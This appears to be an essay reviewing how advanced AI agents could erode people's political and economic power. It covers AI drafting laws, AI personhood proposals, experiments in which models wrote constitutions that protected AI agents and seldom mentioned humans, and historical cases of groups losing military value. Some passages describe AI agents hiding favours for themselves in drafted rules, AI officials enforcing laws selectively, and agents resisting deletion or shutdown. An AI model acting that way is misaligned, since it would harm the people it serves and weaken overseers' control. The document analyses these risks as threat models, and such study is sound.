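Patel calls it naive to rely on making every future AI love humanity enough to give up its surplus. Kulveit replies that this is partly a straw man, and that getting AI to care about what people want is obviously a good idea. Taxing AI agents is compatible with getting them to care about people, since agents that cared even a little would probably accept a higher tax before moving away or trying to change the law.

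Britain's aristocracy fits Kulveit's first objection fairly well. The House of Lords, which mostly represented landowners, kept its power to block laws for decades after industry had overtaken farming. In 1909 the Liberal government's budget proposed new taxes on land, including one on undeveloped land. The Lords rejected it, but after two elections and a threat to create hundreds of new lords, they gave up their veto over taxation in 1911. Their political privilege had outlasted their economic dominance, but it failed when they used it to protect their wealth. The outcome was mild, and Parliament repealed the land taxes in 1920 because they had raised so little. But the lords' opponents were other people, who did not want to make Britain uninhabitable for them.

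### Making law without a vote

A ban on AI voters would not keep AI agents out of lawmaking. Kolt, a law professor, describes agents as subjects, consumers and producers of law. They are subjects in practice because their actions can follow or break the law, whoever is liable. As consumers, they could use contracts and courts to pursue their goals. As producers, they would draft, interpret and enforce rules, including rules that apply to them.

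AI has already begun to help make laws. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law on stolen water meters before learning that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates has said it plans to use AI to write national laws, and the US Department of Transportation is reportedly planning to draft regulations with it. Some federal judges have used AI for research and for drafting opinions. Several Claude models contributed to the constitution that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour, in many cases writing the first draft of a passage.

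In these examples, people chose the task and could reject the result, which protects them as long as they can understand what they are approving. Kolt warns that AI agents might produce rules too quickly for people to keep up, or reason in ways they cannot follow. An agent asked to draft cryptocurrency rules could make them more lenient for agents like itself. An agent drafting a tax code could hide similar favours in the definition of idle land, and human legislators might pass the code without noticing them.

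Enforcement could matter even more. Kolt expects that agents may eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Suppose AI officials audit every human taxpayer each year but only one AI company in a hundred. Both groups would have the same rights on paper, but people would pay far more, so protection would be selective even though no law provided for it.

Kolt also thinks giving AI agents private-law rights could backfire. Companies began as a convenient legal form and became powerful enough to shape the laws that govern them. They do not vote, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the government could not limit their independent spending on elections. AI agents with property could fund campaigns, hire lobbyists and pay people to stand for office. A ban on such spending would be hard to enforce if the money passed through human employees.

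The history of companies is also somewhat reassuring. Democratic governments still tax them, fine them and sometimes break them up, and most people in rich countries are much better off than they were before large companies existed. But companies have needed human workers, managers and customers, who also vote. A company made up of AI agents that sold to other AI agents would not depend on people in these ways.

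Kolt's preferred remedy is legal alignment, which means designing AI agents to follow the law. In the more ambitious version, agents would treat the law as binding instead of obeying only when punishment is likely. This would help against theft, fraud and biased enforcement, but not against an unfair law that was properly passed, because a law-abiding AI tax collector would still collect a ruinous tax.

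### The law in late 2026

AI agents are not legal persons in the United States and have no standing to sue in their own name. Some states have passed laws to keep it that way. Idaho denied personhood to AI in 2022, along with animals, objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade its government bodies to recognise AI as a person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

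These laws rule out AI voters for now, but a later legislature could repeal any of them. They also rule out the property rights that Assadi and others count on to give AI agents a stake in the legal order. They do little to stop agents from acting through people or companies. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can hire people to do things in the physical world. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that some American companies could legally leave all their decisions to software, even after the last human member has left. An AI agent could control a fortune this way without being a person or owning anything itself.

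### Two proposals for AI personhood

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" between people and advanced AI agents. Like Salib and Goldstein, Sekatskaya thinks the threat of deletion gives agents a reason to fight their makers. Her contract would make deleting an agent a crime and give each agent ownership of its weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and of the computing power it needs to exist. Agents would pay taxes, be liable for harm, and help suppress any agent that tried to take over.

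Sekatskaya wants an agent's ownership of its computing power to be inalienable, as a person's right to bodily integrity is. This might well make agents less afraid, but it could leave people with the weaker property rights. A government can tax a family's house, or buy it against their will to build a road. If the family and an agent needed the same electricity, the agent would have the stronger claim. Copying makes this worse, because a million new copies could bring a million new claims to computing power. Sekatskaya leaves open how the law should count agents that can be copied, and which agents would qualify.

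She expects agents to keep the contract partly because they depend on people to maintain power grids and supply chains. She acknowledges that an advanced AI might eventually automate this work, but she thinks starting a war would still be an unnecessary risk. Her reasons count much less against gradual, lawful losses, which would not require a war.

In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) ask whether AI agents could have fundamental rights and still be legally turned off. They distinguish companies, which a government creates and may dissolve, from natural persons, whose rights it can only recognise. An AI agent with a company's rights would pose no special problem, since the government could dissolve it. The harder case is a future AI that qualified as a natural person because it could reason, keep promises and remain the same individual over time. Alexander and Simon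 don't argue for building one.

They suggest that such an agent would have a right to keep existing, but that switching it off would not violate this right if its weights and current state were saved. It would lose its liberty for a while, like a person in quarantine. A trusted AI without personhood would watch for danger and suspend agents that met published criteria. A board of people and AI persons would then review each case, with a representative speaking for the suspended agent. At later reviews, the government might have to justify keeping the agent switched off.

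The scheme could stop an agent planning an attack, but it would be much less useful against agents that bought up farmland or lobbied for a land tax, since neither is a crime. People would also share control of the switch with AI board members. Alexander and Simon note that fundamental rights take precedence over property rights, and that an AI's right to exist might include access to energy, though they don't necessarily endorse this. If courts accepted this argument, the retired teacher could lose both the bidding for electricity and the lawsuit.

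The power to dissolve an AI company gives people more control, but only while they run the government. It also makes AI agents' property less secure. An agent that could lose its legal existence whenever an official chose would have less reason to trust the legal order or defend anyone else's place in it.

### How current models write rules

If AI agents help write laws, it matters whether those laws include people. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had six families of language models draft constitutions for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played all the characters, including an idealist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary. The characters made proposals, debated them, drafted a text and voted on every clause. Humans could enter the virtual world in only half of the sessions.

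The models wrote protections for AI agents but seldom mentioned people. All 40 constitutions prohibited "digital slavery", and 38 had rules about ending an agent's existence. Many guaranteed agents a minimum amount of computing power. People appeared in only 9 of the 20 constitutions for worlds they could enter, and in 4 of the 20 for worlds they could not. Only 33 of the 627 clauses mentioned people, and Google's Gemini wrote 18 of those.

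This is weak evidence about how AI agents would treat people in a real legislature. The instructions presented humans as visitors to a world that AI agents owned and did not list them among those whose rights and duties the constitution should cover, so leaving humans out may have been a reasonable reading of the task. The difference between 9 and 4 could also easily be luck, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six if letting humans in made no difference. The models were fairly small or old by late 2026, and one model arguing with itself is a poor substitute for a real assembly.

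Still, Ricaud and Galushko sensibly conclude that whoever sets the task has to ask for protections for people. A legislature could easily do this today, but it would be harder if AI agents also decided which laws needed drafting.

In an earlier experiment, Laurito, Davis, Grietzer and colleagues, including Kulveit, tested whether models favour text written by AI (*AI–AI Bias*, PNAS, 2025). They asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to choose between two products, two scientific papers or two films, based on one description written by a person and one written by a language model. The models tended to choose the option that AI had described, and did so more often than human judges.

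If AI agents chose suppliers, tenants or borrowers in the same way, people who wrote their own applications could lose business without anyone intending to discriminate against them. But the models were comparing descriptions, not judging whether humans deserved equal treatment, and they may have been responding to a familiar style. The human comparison came from only 13 research assistants, so it is a rough guide to which descriptions were better. The models are also several generations old. Applicants could avoid the disadvantage by having an AI write for them, as many already do, but they would have to pay for a good one.

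## What the capacity for force has won for ordinary people

Lawmakers who had little use for people might still hesitate to ruin them if people could fight back. This fear may explain why so many people can vote. In the 1820s few Europeans had any say in who governed them, but a century later nearly every man in Western Europe could vote. The elites who allowed this expected poorer voters to tax them, but Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that they extended the vote to prevent revolution. If they are right, machines that can fight and keep watch could remove one of rulers' main reasons for sharing power.

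### When a revolt pays

Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures, starts from a simple case. A rich elite receives a share θ of a country's income, and the poor receive the rest, 1 − θ. The poor have no vote but can revolt, and a revolt always succeeds. The fighting permanently destroys a share μ of the economy, and the poor keep everything that is left. They gain by revolting if

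1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Under the revolution constraint, rulers must make concessions when a revolt would leave the excluded better off. If fighting would destroy 30% of the economy and the poor would take the rest, rulers have to leave them at least 70% of income.

Real revolts often fail. The following extension, which is not Acemoglu's, gives a revolt a probability p of succeeding and assumes that failed rebels lose everything. Revolting then pays if

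p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

With μ at 0.3, rulers have to leave the poor these shares of income:

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | If failed rebels lose everything | If failed rebels keep half their income |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 35% | 47% |
| 10% | 7% | 13% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rulers can therefore keep more by punishing failed rebels harshly as well as by defeating them. If rebels lost nothing by failing, even a tiny chance of success would force rulers to leave the poor the full 70%.

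Seven per cent might be plenty in a much richer world. If the economy grew to 20 times its present size, 7% of it would be worth more than everything the world produces now. But when a revolt has no chance of succeeding, people get only what rulers choose to give them.

### A promise that outlasts the danger

People are seldom ready to revolt. When a failed harvest or a lost war brings crowds into the streets, most people are back at work a few months later. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why elites gave people the vote instead of paying them to go home.

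Suppose the poor normally get 20% of income, and a successful revolt would give them 50% permanently. The elite could offer to raise their share to 60% while the danger of revolt lasts. The poor would accept if they expected the extra payments to continue. But if the danger returns in only one year in ten, and people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, extra payments that stop whenever the danger passes are worth about as much as a permanent 7.6% of income. The offer is then worth less to the poor than a permanent 28% share, so they revolt.

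The vote solves this problem because a poor majority can keep setting taxes even in years when it could not revolt. Acemoglu shows that elites can credibly promise somewhat more if people threaten to revolt at the next opportunity over any broken promise. Even then, people cannot believe every promise.

A group that is always dangerous may be less likely to get the vote. In the example, temporary payments would prevent a revolt if the danger returned in at least 72% of years, because the elite would have to pay in most years. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits late nineteenth-century Germany, where rulers facing Europe's largest socialist party introduced a welfare state but put off real parliamentary democracy until 1919. They suggest that Taiwan's land reform similarly calmed the countryside and delayed democracy.

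Their model assumes that elites can never take the vote back. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but a new law took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year. Votes can also win redistribution long after elites have stopped fearing a revolt. Ova (2026) notes in *Crisis without Collapse* that the United States and Finland had almost the same income inequality before taxes and benefits in 2019, but Finland had much less afterwards. Elections and parties explain this difference better than Ova's claim that elites redistribute exactly as much as they must to prevent a revolution, since Finns hardly seemed more likely to revolt than Americans.

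If AI is going to weaken people's capacity for force, this argument gives them a reason to use that capacity to win lasting rights while they still have it. Those rights would face a harder test than the vote did in Britain, because workers there who distrusted the reform of 1832 could riot again in 1866, while people who had permanently lost the capacity for force could not.

### How much fear explains

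When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced his reform bill in 1831, he said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Riots had broken out across southern England the year before. The resulting Act raised the electorate to 813,000, in a country of about 24 million people. Parliament rejected further reform in the 1850s, when there was little unrest. In 1867, a year after riots in London's Hyde Park, it nearly doubled the electorate to 2.5 million.

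Speeches are weak evidence, since politicians who want reform have reason to exaggerate the danger of refusing it. Aidt and Jensen tested the argument more systematically in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), using European suffrage from 1820 to 1938. Nobody can directly measure how frightened a government was, so they counted revolutions in other countries, which might encourage rebels and alarm rulers at home. In 12 Western European countries, an extra revolution elsewhere in Europe went with an immediate rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, and about 30 points in the long run. It also raised the odds of a major suffrage reform that year by 75%, which would turn a 5% chance of reform into about 8%.

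Revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, so Aidt and Jensen accounted for the number of liberal writers each country had at home and in exile. The result hardly changed. Nearby revolutions had larger effects than distant ones, and the effect was weaker in more unequal countries, where elites had more to lose from democracy. When they added southern and eastern Europe, for a total of up to 21 countries, the effect was smaller but still present. The evidence comes from only 16 major revolutions, many in the same few years, so it cannot completely separate fear from imitation, but it is still good evidence that unrest hastened reform.

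Using worldwide data, *Conquered or Granted?* finds that the poorer classes generally won the vote by threatening revolution, while women gained it mainly because politicians wanted their support. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck counted the riots of 1830 and 1831 within 10 kilometres of 244 English constituencies and concluded that nearby violence helped the reformers win the 1831 election. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, objects that their statistical method inflates their main estimates, which are two to five times as large as simpler ones.

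Rulers facing a revolt can also use force. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they widen the vote only if they would lose more from repression than from democracy. Suppose an elite would lose 10 a year under democracy and values each year's loss at 90% of the one before, for a total of 100. It would widen the vote if a crackdown meant losing 120, but would order the crackdown if it meant losing only 50. If rulers' losses from repression fell, they could therefore stop making concessions even if rebels were as strong as ever.

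Better weapons seem to have helped autocracies avoid becoming democracies. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression between 1820 and 2010. These technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, and they made democracy less likely. According to *The Perils of Modern Arms*, which summarises the study, autocracies with more advanced arms than the median were half as likely to become democracies as others with similar incomes. Resistance movements raised the chance of democracy only in countries where weapons had not advanced faster than the economy. Autocrats determined to keep power may also buy more weapons, which would explain part of the difference, but Hariri and Wingender present evidence that the weapons themselves mattered.

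### Elites with their own reasons

Britain may never have been close to revolution. The Chartists, a mass movement for workers' votes, held their largest demonstration in April 1848, and Prince Albert wrote the next day that the revolution had "ended in smoke." Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that many elite voters had good reasons to widen the vote even without any threat.

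The argument starts from the favours that politicians used to win elections. Suppose a town has 100 voters, of whom 80 always vote for the same party and 20 are undecided. A party with £100 to spend can give each undecided voter £5 or build a drain worth £1.50 to everyone. It pays the undecided voters, and the other 80 get nothing. If reform raises the number of voters to 1,000, with 200 undecided, £100 gives each undecided voter only 50p, and the party wins more votes by building the drain. The 80 loyal voters therefore gain from sharing their power, because they now get the drain.

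Public spending in nineteenth-century Britain is hard to explain if elites widened the vote mainly to promise the poor more money. Spending on poor relief fell from 2% of national income in 1820 to under 1% for most of the century. Meanwhile, local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Towns badly needed drains, since in the 1830s life expectancy in large provincial cities was about 29 years and cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

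Larger transfers to the poor came later, and taxes more than doubled as a share of national product between 1867 and 1927. Lizzeri and Persico accept that self-interest and fear could have worked together. People who share a country with AI agents can take little comfort from their account, though. Rich voters wanted clean water for the poor partly because cholera could kill the rich too. AI agents would not catch cholera, and a few people served by machines might be able to live far away from everyone else.

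Politicians may also extend the vote to find new supporters against their rivals. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that this explains the British reform of 1867. The Conservatives who passed it increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the countryside, where they were strongest, and they lost the next election. But members of a divided coalition might still look for allies among ordinary people, as long as those people had something to contribute.

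### Soldiers who could ask for something

Governments have also needed ordinary people to fight for them. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compared conscription and voting rights around the world since the Napoleonic wars. Conscription made governments more likely to extend voting rights, but only during wars. This is consistent with soldiers having the most bargaining power when the state is most dependent on them.

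Aidt and Jensen found a similar pattern in Western Europe, where being at war coincided with an immediate rise of about three to four percentage points in the share of men who could vote. However, war did not reliably predict the timing of major reforms. In 1918 a British law gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or over who had served in the war. It also took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

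Military service did not always bring political rights. Although more than a million Indians served in the First World War, the British reform of 1919 gave only a small minority of Indians the vote. Indian soldiers were useful to Britain, but most of them could not threaten the government in London.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of how AI might affect democracy, thinks the need for soldiers and educated workers explains the rise of democracy better than elites' fear of revolt. Countries where civilians own many guns are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air force to bring down Muammar Gaddafi.

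Private gun ownership is a poor measure of whether people can revolt. The soldiers who joined the crowds in Petrograd in February 1917 carried rifles the tsar's government had issued. A mass army gives ordinary people training, weapons and officers they know, so a ruler has most reason to fear the soldiers he most needs. Machines could end both his need for them and his fear of them. Von Knebel expects military automation to make coups against autocrats less likely as well.

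### Three groups that lost their military value

People have fared differently once their rulers no longer needed them to fight. Tenants in the Scottish Highlands lost their homes and Japan's samurai lost much of their income, but many European nobles stayed rich for centuries.

Before 1746 a Highland chief's power depended partly on how many men he could bring to a fight, so he had reason to keep many tenants even if they paid little rent. After government troops defeated the last Jacobite rising at Culloden, Parliament banned weapons in much of the Highlands and abolished the chiefs' hereditary courts and the tenures that required military service. Chiefs became ordinary landlords, who could earn more from sheep than from small farmers. Over the next century, landlords removed many thousands of families. Agents for the Sutherland estate evicted several thousand people between 1807 and 1821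 and moved many of them to small plots on the coast.

The tenants still had military value for a time, because the British army recruited heavily in the Highlands from the 1750s. *More Fruitful than the Soil* (Mackillop, 2000) describes landlords who offered land to families in return for recruits. This gave some tenants reason to hope they could stay. But the Sutherland family raised a regiment from its tenants in 1799 and began large removals eight years later. Clearances became more common after 1815, when the wars with France had ended and cattle and kelp prices had fallen.

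The samurai made up about 5% of Japan's population and lived on hereditary stipends. In 1873 the new government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed a warrior class. In 1876 the government replaced the stipends, one of its largest expenses, with bonds worth about 5 to 14 years' income, and forbade most samurai to wear swords in public. Many poorer samurai could not live on the interest, and inflation soon reduced its value. Tens of thousands joined the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, which a largely conscript army defeated in a few months. Many others became officials, teachers, policemen or officers.

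European nobles gave up their private armies more gradually. Tudor kings restricted the armed followers that English lords could keep, and in 1626 the French crown ordered the destruction of fortresses away from the borders. Nobles in both countries generally kept their estates. In Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, nobles agreed in 1653 to pay for the ruler's army. In return, he confirmed their privileges and their power over the peasants. The nobles' descendants became army officers and local administrators.

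Legal ownership partly explains why the nobles did best. They held title to their land, while most Highland tenants had only a customary claim that the courts did not recognise. The samurai had a recognised claim to payments from the government, but the government could end them by decree. English monks, however, also had good legal title and still lost their land. Nobles were also safer because rulers still needed them to command troops, judge disputes and collect taxes, and many sat in the bodies that made the law.

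It also mattered who gained from each group's loss. Highland chiefs had once protected their tenants, but they profited from removing them. The former samurai who ran the Japanese government sympathized with their old class and had good reason to fear it, and they probably issued the bonds for both reasons. The nobles of Brandenburg made their bargain while the ruler still needed their consent to raise money.

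Three cases this different cannot show which advantage mattered most, but none of these groups kept its position simply because it had once been useful. Someone living on payments from an AI-run government would be closest to the samurai, though the samurai had the advantage of former comrades in office.

### How far machines have replaced soldiers

By late 2026 armies had automated much of the work of finding and hitting targets, but far less of controlling a population. *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, describes a US Army corps that used Maven, software that combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors. With it, about 20 people could do targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

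Human approval of a strike can be very brief. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that software called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts checked each target independently.

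The war in Ukraine shows how much of the fighting uncrewed weapons can do. A senior member of Ukraine's parliament told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones, which its soldiers operated remotely. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research institute, reported in 2025 that AI guidance in the last part of a drone's flight could raise its success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

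Yet Ukraine still needed a great many people to hold trenches, repair machines and move supplies. It lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25 in 2024, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January 2025 that its forces numbered 880,000. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but according to press reports it had received only hundreds by the deadline. Pentagon rules require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but they do not require a person to approve every shot.

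Ruling a hostile population also means searching houses, guarding prisoners, questioning suspects and keeping the water running. Robots could not do most of this reliably without human help, so rulers still depended on large numbers of soldiers, police and officials. But people could lose much of their influence well before machines replaced every soldier, because a small loyal force with enough drones might defeat a crowd that would have overwhelmed it a generation earlier.

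### Refusal by soldiers and officials

Many revolts have succeeded because soldiers would not fire. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against East Germany's government while armed police and troops stood by, and the order to attack never came. Earlier that year, a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, had refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing, but the government found other units that obeyed, and they killed hundreds of people at least.

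Refusal is more likely to matter when a ruler needs many people to cooperate. Suppose a crackdown needs ten units, and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If automation lets the ruler manage with two units, the chance that both obey is 64%.

With machines, the decision whether to obey an order might come much earlier, during training. Thousands of drones running the same AI model would probably all obey or all refuse, so their behaviour would depend on whoever had trained the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends that developers make military AI follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. An army of such machines could be harder to misuse than a human one. But a ruler who controlled the training could remove the safeguard, and soldiers who might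 have objected would no longer control the weapons.

Officials can refuse as well. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, many senior civil servants ignored the new government's orders, the central bank refused it money, and a general strike shut down the city. The putsch collapsed within five days. Strikes also rely on people's value as workers, but the civil servants had a separate power because no order took effect without them. Rulers who could issue payments, permits and instructions through obedient AI agents would need far fewer civil servants.

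### Insurgency and sabotage

People who cannot win a battle may still make ruling them more trouble than it is worth. The Taliban outlasted a much stronger American army over 20 years in Afghanistan, even though the Americans controlled the air. But the United States could leave without giving up anything it needed at home. Rulers fighting over their own power stations and data centres would have much stronger reasons to stay, and AI agents might not tire of a war as voters do.

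Cheap drones help rebels as well as governments. In October 2023 an alliance of armed groups in Myanmar overran many army posts, partly by dropping bombs from modified commercial drones. The army then acquired many drones of its own and later retook some of the lost ground. Rebels may gain a temporary advantage this way, but the side with more factories can usually copy their methods.

Sabotage needs fewer people. In December 2022, gunfire at two electrical substations in North Carolina cut off power to about 45,000 homes and businesses. An economy run by AI agents would depend even more on electricity. If saboteurs could cost the rulers 5% of their income every year, the rulers would be better off conceding anything less than 5%, if the sabotage then stopped. But guarding the power lines or building new ones out of reach might be cheaper than conceding.

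The threat to cut off electricity is difficult to use because hospitals and homes need the same supply as the machines. A long blackout would harm people before it stopped machines with their own generators. A few saboteurs also cannot promise that everyone else will stop once the rulers make concessions. To make that promise, people need an organisation that can speak for them and restrain its members.

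### Organisation

Acemoglu and Robinson treat the poor as a single player, which leaves out much of the difficulty of revolting. A protester risks death or prison but hardly changes the result, so each person may stay at home and hope that others will go. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by assuming that revolutionaries can deny the rewards to those who took no part. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects that a group's interests alone are not enough to predict what it will do. People may be desperately poor, greatly outnumber their rulers and still not revolt.

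AI could make organising harder. Ova argues that people in a crowded square can see how many others are angry, while personalised media can leave a million people with the same grievance unaware of one another. AI analysts could identify organisers early, as Borretti fears. But people who had AI agents that their rulers did not control could use them to plan, translate and check rumours.

People may also fail to resist slow losses. In Ova's model, they revolt only after a sudden fall in living standards, and only until they get used to being poorer, which takes roughly four to nine years. The result is theoretical, and people have sometimes fought over old wrongs, but it suggests that land taxes rising a little every year might meet less resistance than an open seizure, even if both left people with equally little.

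Peaceful movements have often done better than armed ones. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people and make soldiers and officials more willing to change sides. Movements may choose peaceful methods where they already expect to win, so the comparison probably overstates the advantage of those methods. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, and only 8% of violent ones.

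The Highlanders eventually won some protection through organisation, long after their landlords had stopped needing fighters. In the 1880s small tenants, known as crofters, refused to pay rent, occupied grazing land and fought with police on the island of Skye. The government sent marines but also set up an inquiry. The Reform Act of 1884 gave many crofters the vote, and the next year they elected several of their own candidates to Parliament. In 1886 Parliament passed a law giving crofters secure tenure and fair rents. Even though the government depended on elections and was reluctant to shoot its own citizens, the law did not return the land the crofters' grandparents had lost.

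## What people are worth as workers and taxpayers

The crofters could withhold rent and elect their own candidates, but most people in natural states had no vote and little hope of winning a fight. Ruling coalitions still seldom took everything these people produced. A lord who took the whole harvest would have found little planted the next spring. Because rulers lived off working people's labor, those people had some protection that did not depend on weapons, courts or kindness.

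### How much a coalition takes

One model of this restraint comes from van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel (2016), in *The economics of violence in natural states*. Its producers cannot fight or defend themselves. They choose how much effort, φ, to put in, and their output is

βφ^α.

Here β represents technology, and α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to effort. If α is 0.6, working 1% harder raises output by about 0.6%. Economists usually read φ in this formula as capital per worker, so effort can include tools, animals and drainage as well as hours in the field.

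Effort is costly, so producers stop when a little more of it would cost them more than it earned after tax. A higher tax makes them stop sooner. If the coalition takes a share τ of output, its income is proportional to

τ(1 − τ)^(α/(1 − α)).

This is largest when τ is 1 − α. The table shows what happens at that tax rate if the coalition controls the whole country. In each row, output would be 100 without the tax.

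| α | Best tax for the coalition | Output | Coalition's income | What producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 46.5 | 18.6 | 27.9 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 59.7 | 41.8 | 17.9 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 85.4 | 81.1 | 4.3 |

If α is 0.6 and a greedy coalition raises its tax from 40% to 70%, output falls to 16.4 and the coalition's own income falls to 11.5. If α is 0.05, the coalition can take nearly everything because producers barely change what they do. The more a higher tax would shrink output, the better protected producers are. The country's wealth doesn't affect the tax rate, because β drops out of the calculation.

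The model also includes warlords, specialists in violence outside the coalition. They take everything they control, because each is too small to affect the harvest much and cannot count on being there for the next one. When the coalition's best tax is low, members earn less, so more specialists choose to raid.

Suppose that a coalition with as many members as the warlords would control two-thirds of output, and that doubling a group's size makes it about 1.4 times as strong. With α at 0.6, warlords control 38% of output, and producers lose 63% of what they make although the coalition taxes only 40%. Producers lose 78% with α at 0.3 and 96% with α at 0.05. A coalition of companies or AI agents could have the same difficulty if its members earned more by taking all they could than by holding back.

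### The need for living workers

The model lets a coalition take 95% of a harvest even if producers would starve on the rest. Real elites could not do this for long. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) estimates how close elites in 28 societies came to taking the most they could without starving producers. The societies range from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. Most of the estimates come from social tables, which list a society's classes with their sizes and average incomes.

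In one example, a society has 100 people, each of whom needs 10 units of income to survive. If total income is 1,050 and 99 people get just enough to live on, the last person can have 60. If total income rises to 2,000, that person can have 1,010, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 100, rises from 4.7 to 49.5. The more income a society has beyond what its people need to survive, the more unequal it can be without killing its workers.

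For a tiny elite, the highest possible Gini is

100 × (1 − subsistence income / average income).

Milanovic and colleagues define a society's extraction ratio as its actual Gini divided by this maximum. The ratio averaged 77% across the 28 societies and was lowest in Java in 1924, at 48%. In England and Wales, it fell from 69% in 1290 to 55% in 1759, then rose to 61% by 1801.

These numbers are rough, because the calculation assumes that a person could survive on $300 a year at 1990 prices and because incomes in the distant past are uncertain. The ratio also measures inequality whatever its cause, so a merchant's profit counts the same as a lord's rent. But the pattern fits the idea that elites usually took much of what they could without destroying their workforce. Revolts and the cost of policing also limited how much they took.

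Milanovic and colleagues explain the floor by pointing out that if one person took all the income, everyone else would soon die. Even a ruler who cared nothing for his subjects needed them alive, fit to work and able to raise children.

This protected the workforce as a whole better than it protected individual workers. The estimates are 113% for Mughal India in 1750 and 106% for New Spain in 1790. Measurement error may explain why they exceed 100%, but Milanovic and colleagues also think some people there may have been dying of hunger or forced labour. On Jamaica's sugar plantations in the eighteenth century, deaths exceeded births, and owners bought more captives from Africa to replace the dead. Owners had less reason to keep their workers alive when they could buy replacements cheaply.

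Today's elites leave people far more than the minimum. In the countries that now cover roughly the same territories, the extraction ratio averages 44%, although the average Gini has fallen only slightly, from 46 to 41. Output grew enormously, and elites did not take all the growth. The need to keep workers alive cannot explain why elites leave so much, because survival would take only a small fraction of a modern economy's income. Modern work depends much more on schooling, health and willing effort, which would suffer if elites took more, and most rich countries also let workers vote.

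### When machines do the work

The formula suggests that the coalition's best tax would approach 100% if human effort added almost nothing to output. But a low α does not by itself mean that people are useless, because in the usual reading of the formula the rest of output comes from labour. A coalition with α at 0.05 would still need people to work the fields. The model has to include machines to describe an economy that can manage without them.

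In our own extension of van Besouw and colleagues' model, suppose the coalition owns machines that produce 990 a year, while people produce 10 by their own effort, with α at 0.6. The coalition keeps the 990 and taxes people's output at 40%, as before, which leaves people with 6, or 0.6% of the total. Their share of income is far smaller than it was without the machines, but they are no poorer.

They become poorer if the machines could use what they live on. Suppose a family grows $5,000 worth of food a year on land that could earn $20,000 under solar panels. The coalition collects $2,000 by taxing the family and $20,000 by evicting it. In general, it gains from leaving people where they are only if

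(1 − α)Y > R,

where *Y* is what they produce and *R* is what their land and energy would earn without them. In most natural states *R* was small, since land without peasants yielded little. It was larger in the Highlands, where landlords could bring in sheep. AI could lower *Y*, by making human work less valuable, and raise *R* at the same time.

The model is also a poor guide to the seizure of savings, because its tax falls on output. Seizing a retired worker's shares would not make him work less. People might save less in future, but that would deter a coalition only if it needed their savings, and AI agents or the coalition itself could provide savings instead. The remaining reason not to seize them is Assadi's argument that doing so would frighten other owners.

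The producers in the model also cannot vote or move away, and the coalition sets its tax only once. A government that cared about voters, or competed with its neighbours for residents, might tax people lightly even when it had no economic reason to.

### States without taxpayers

Modern states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and obey most laws without constant force. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence is a large part of why states serve people at all. People influence their societies deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. Kulveit and colleagues think that this second kind of influence may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

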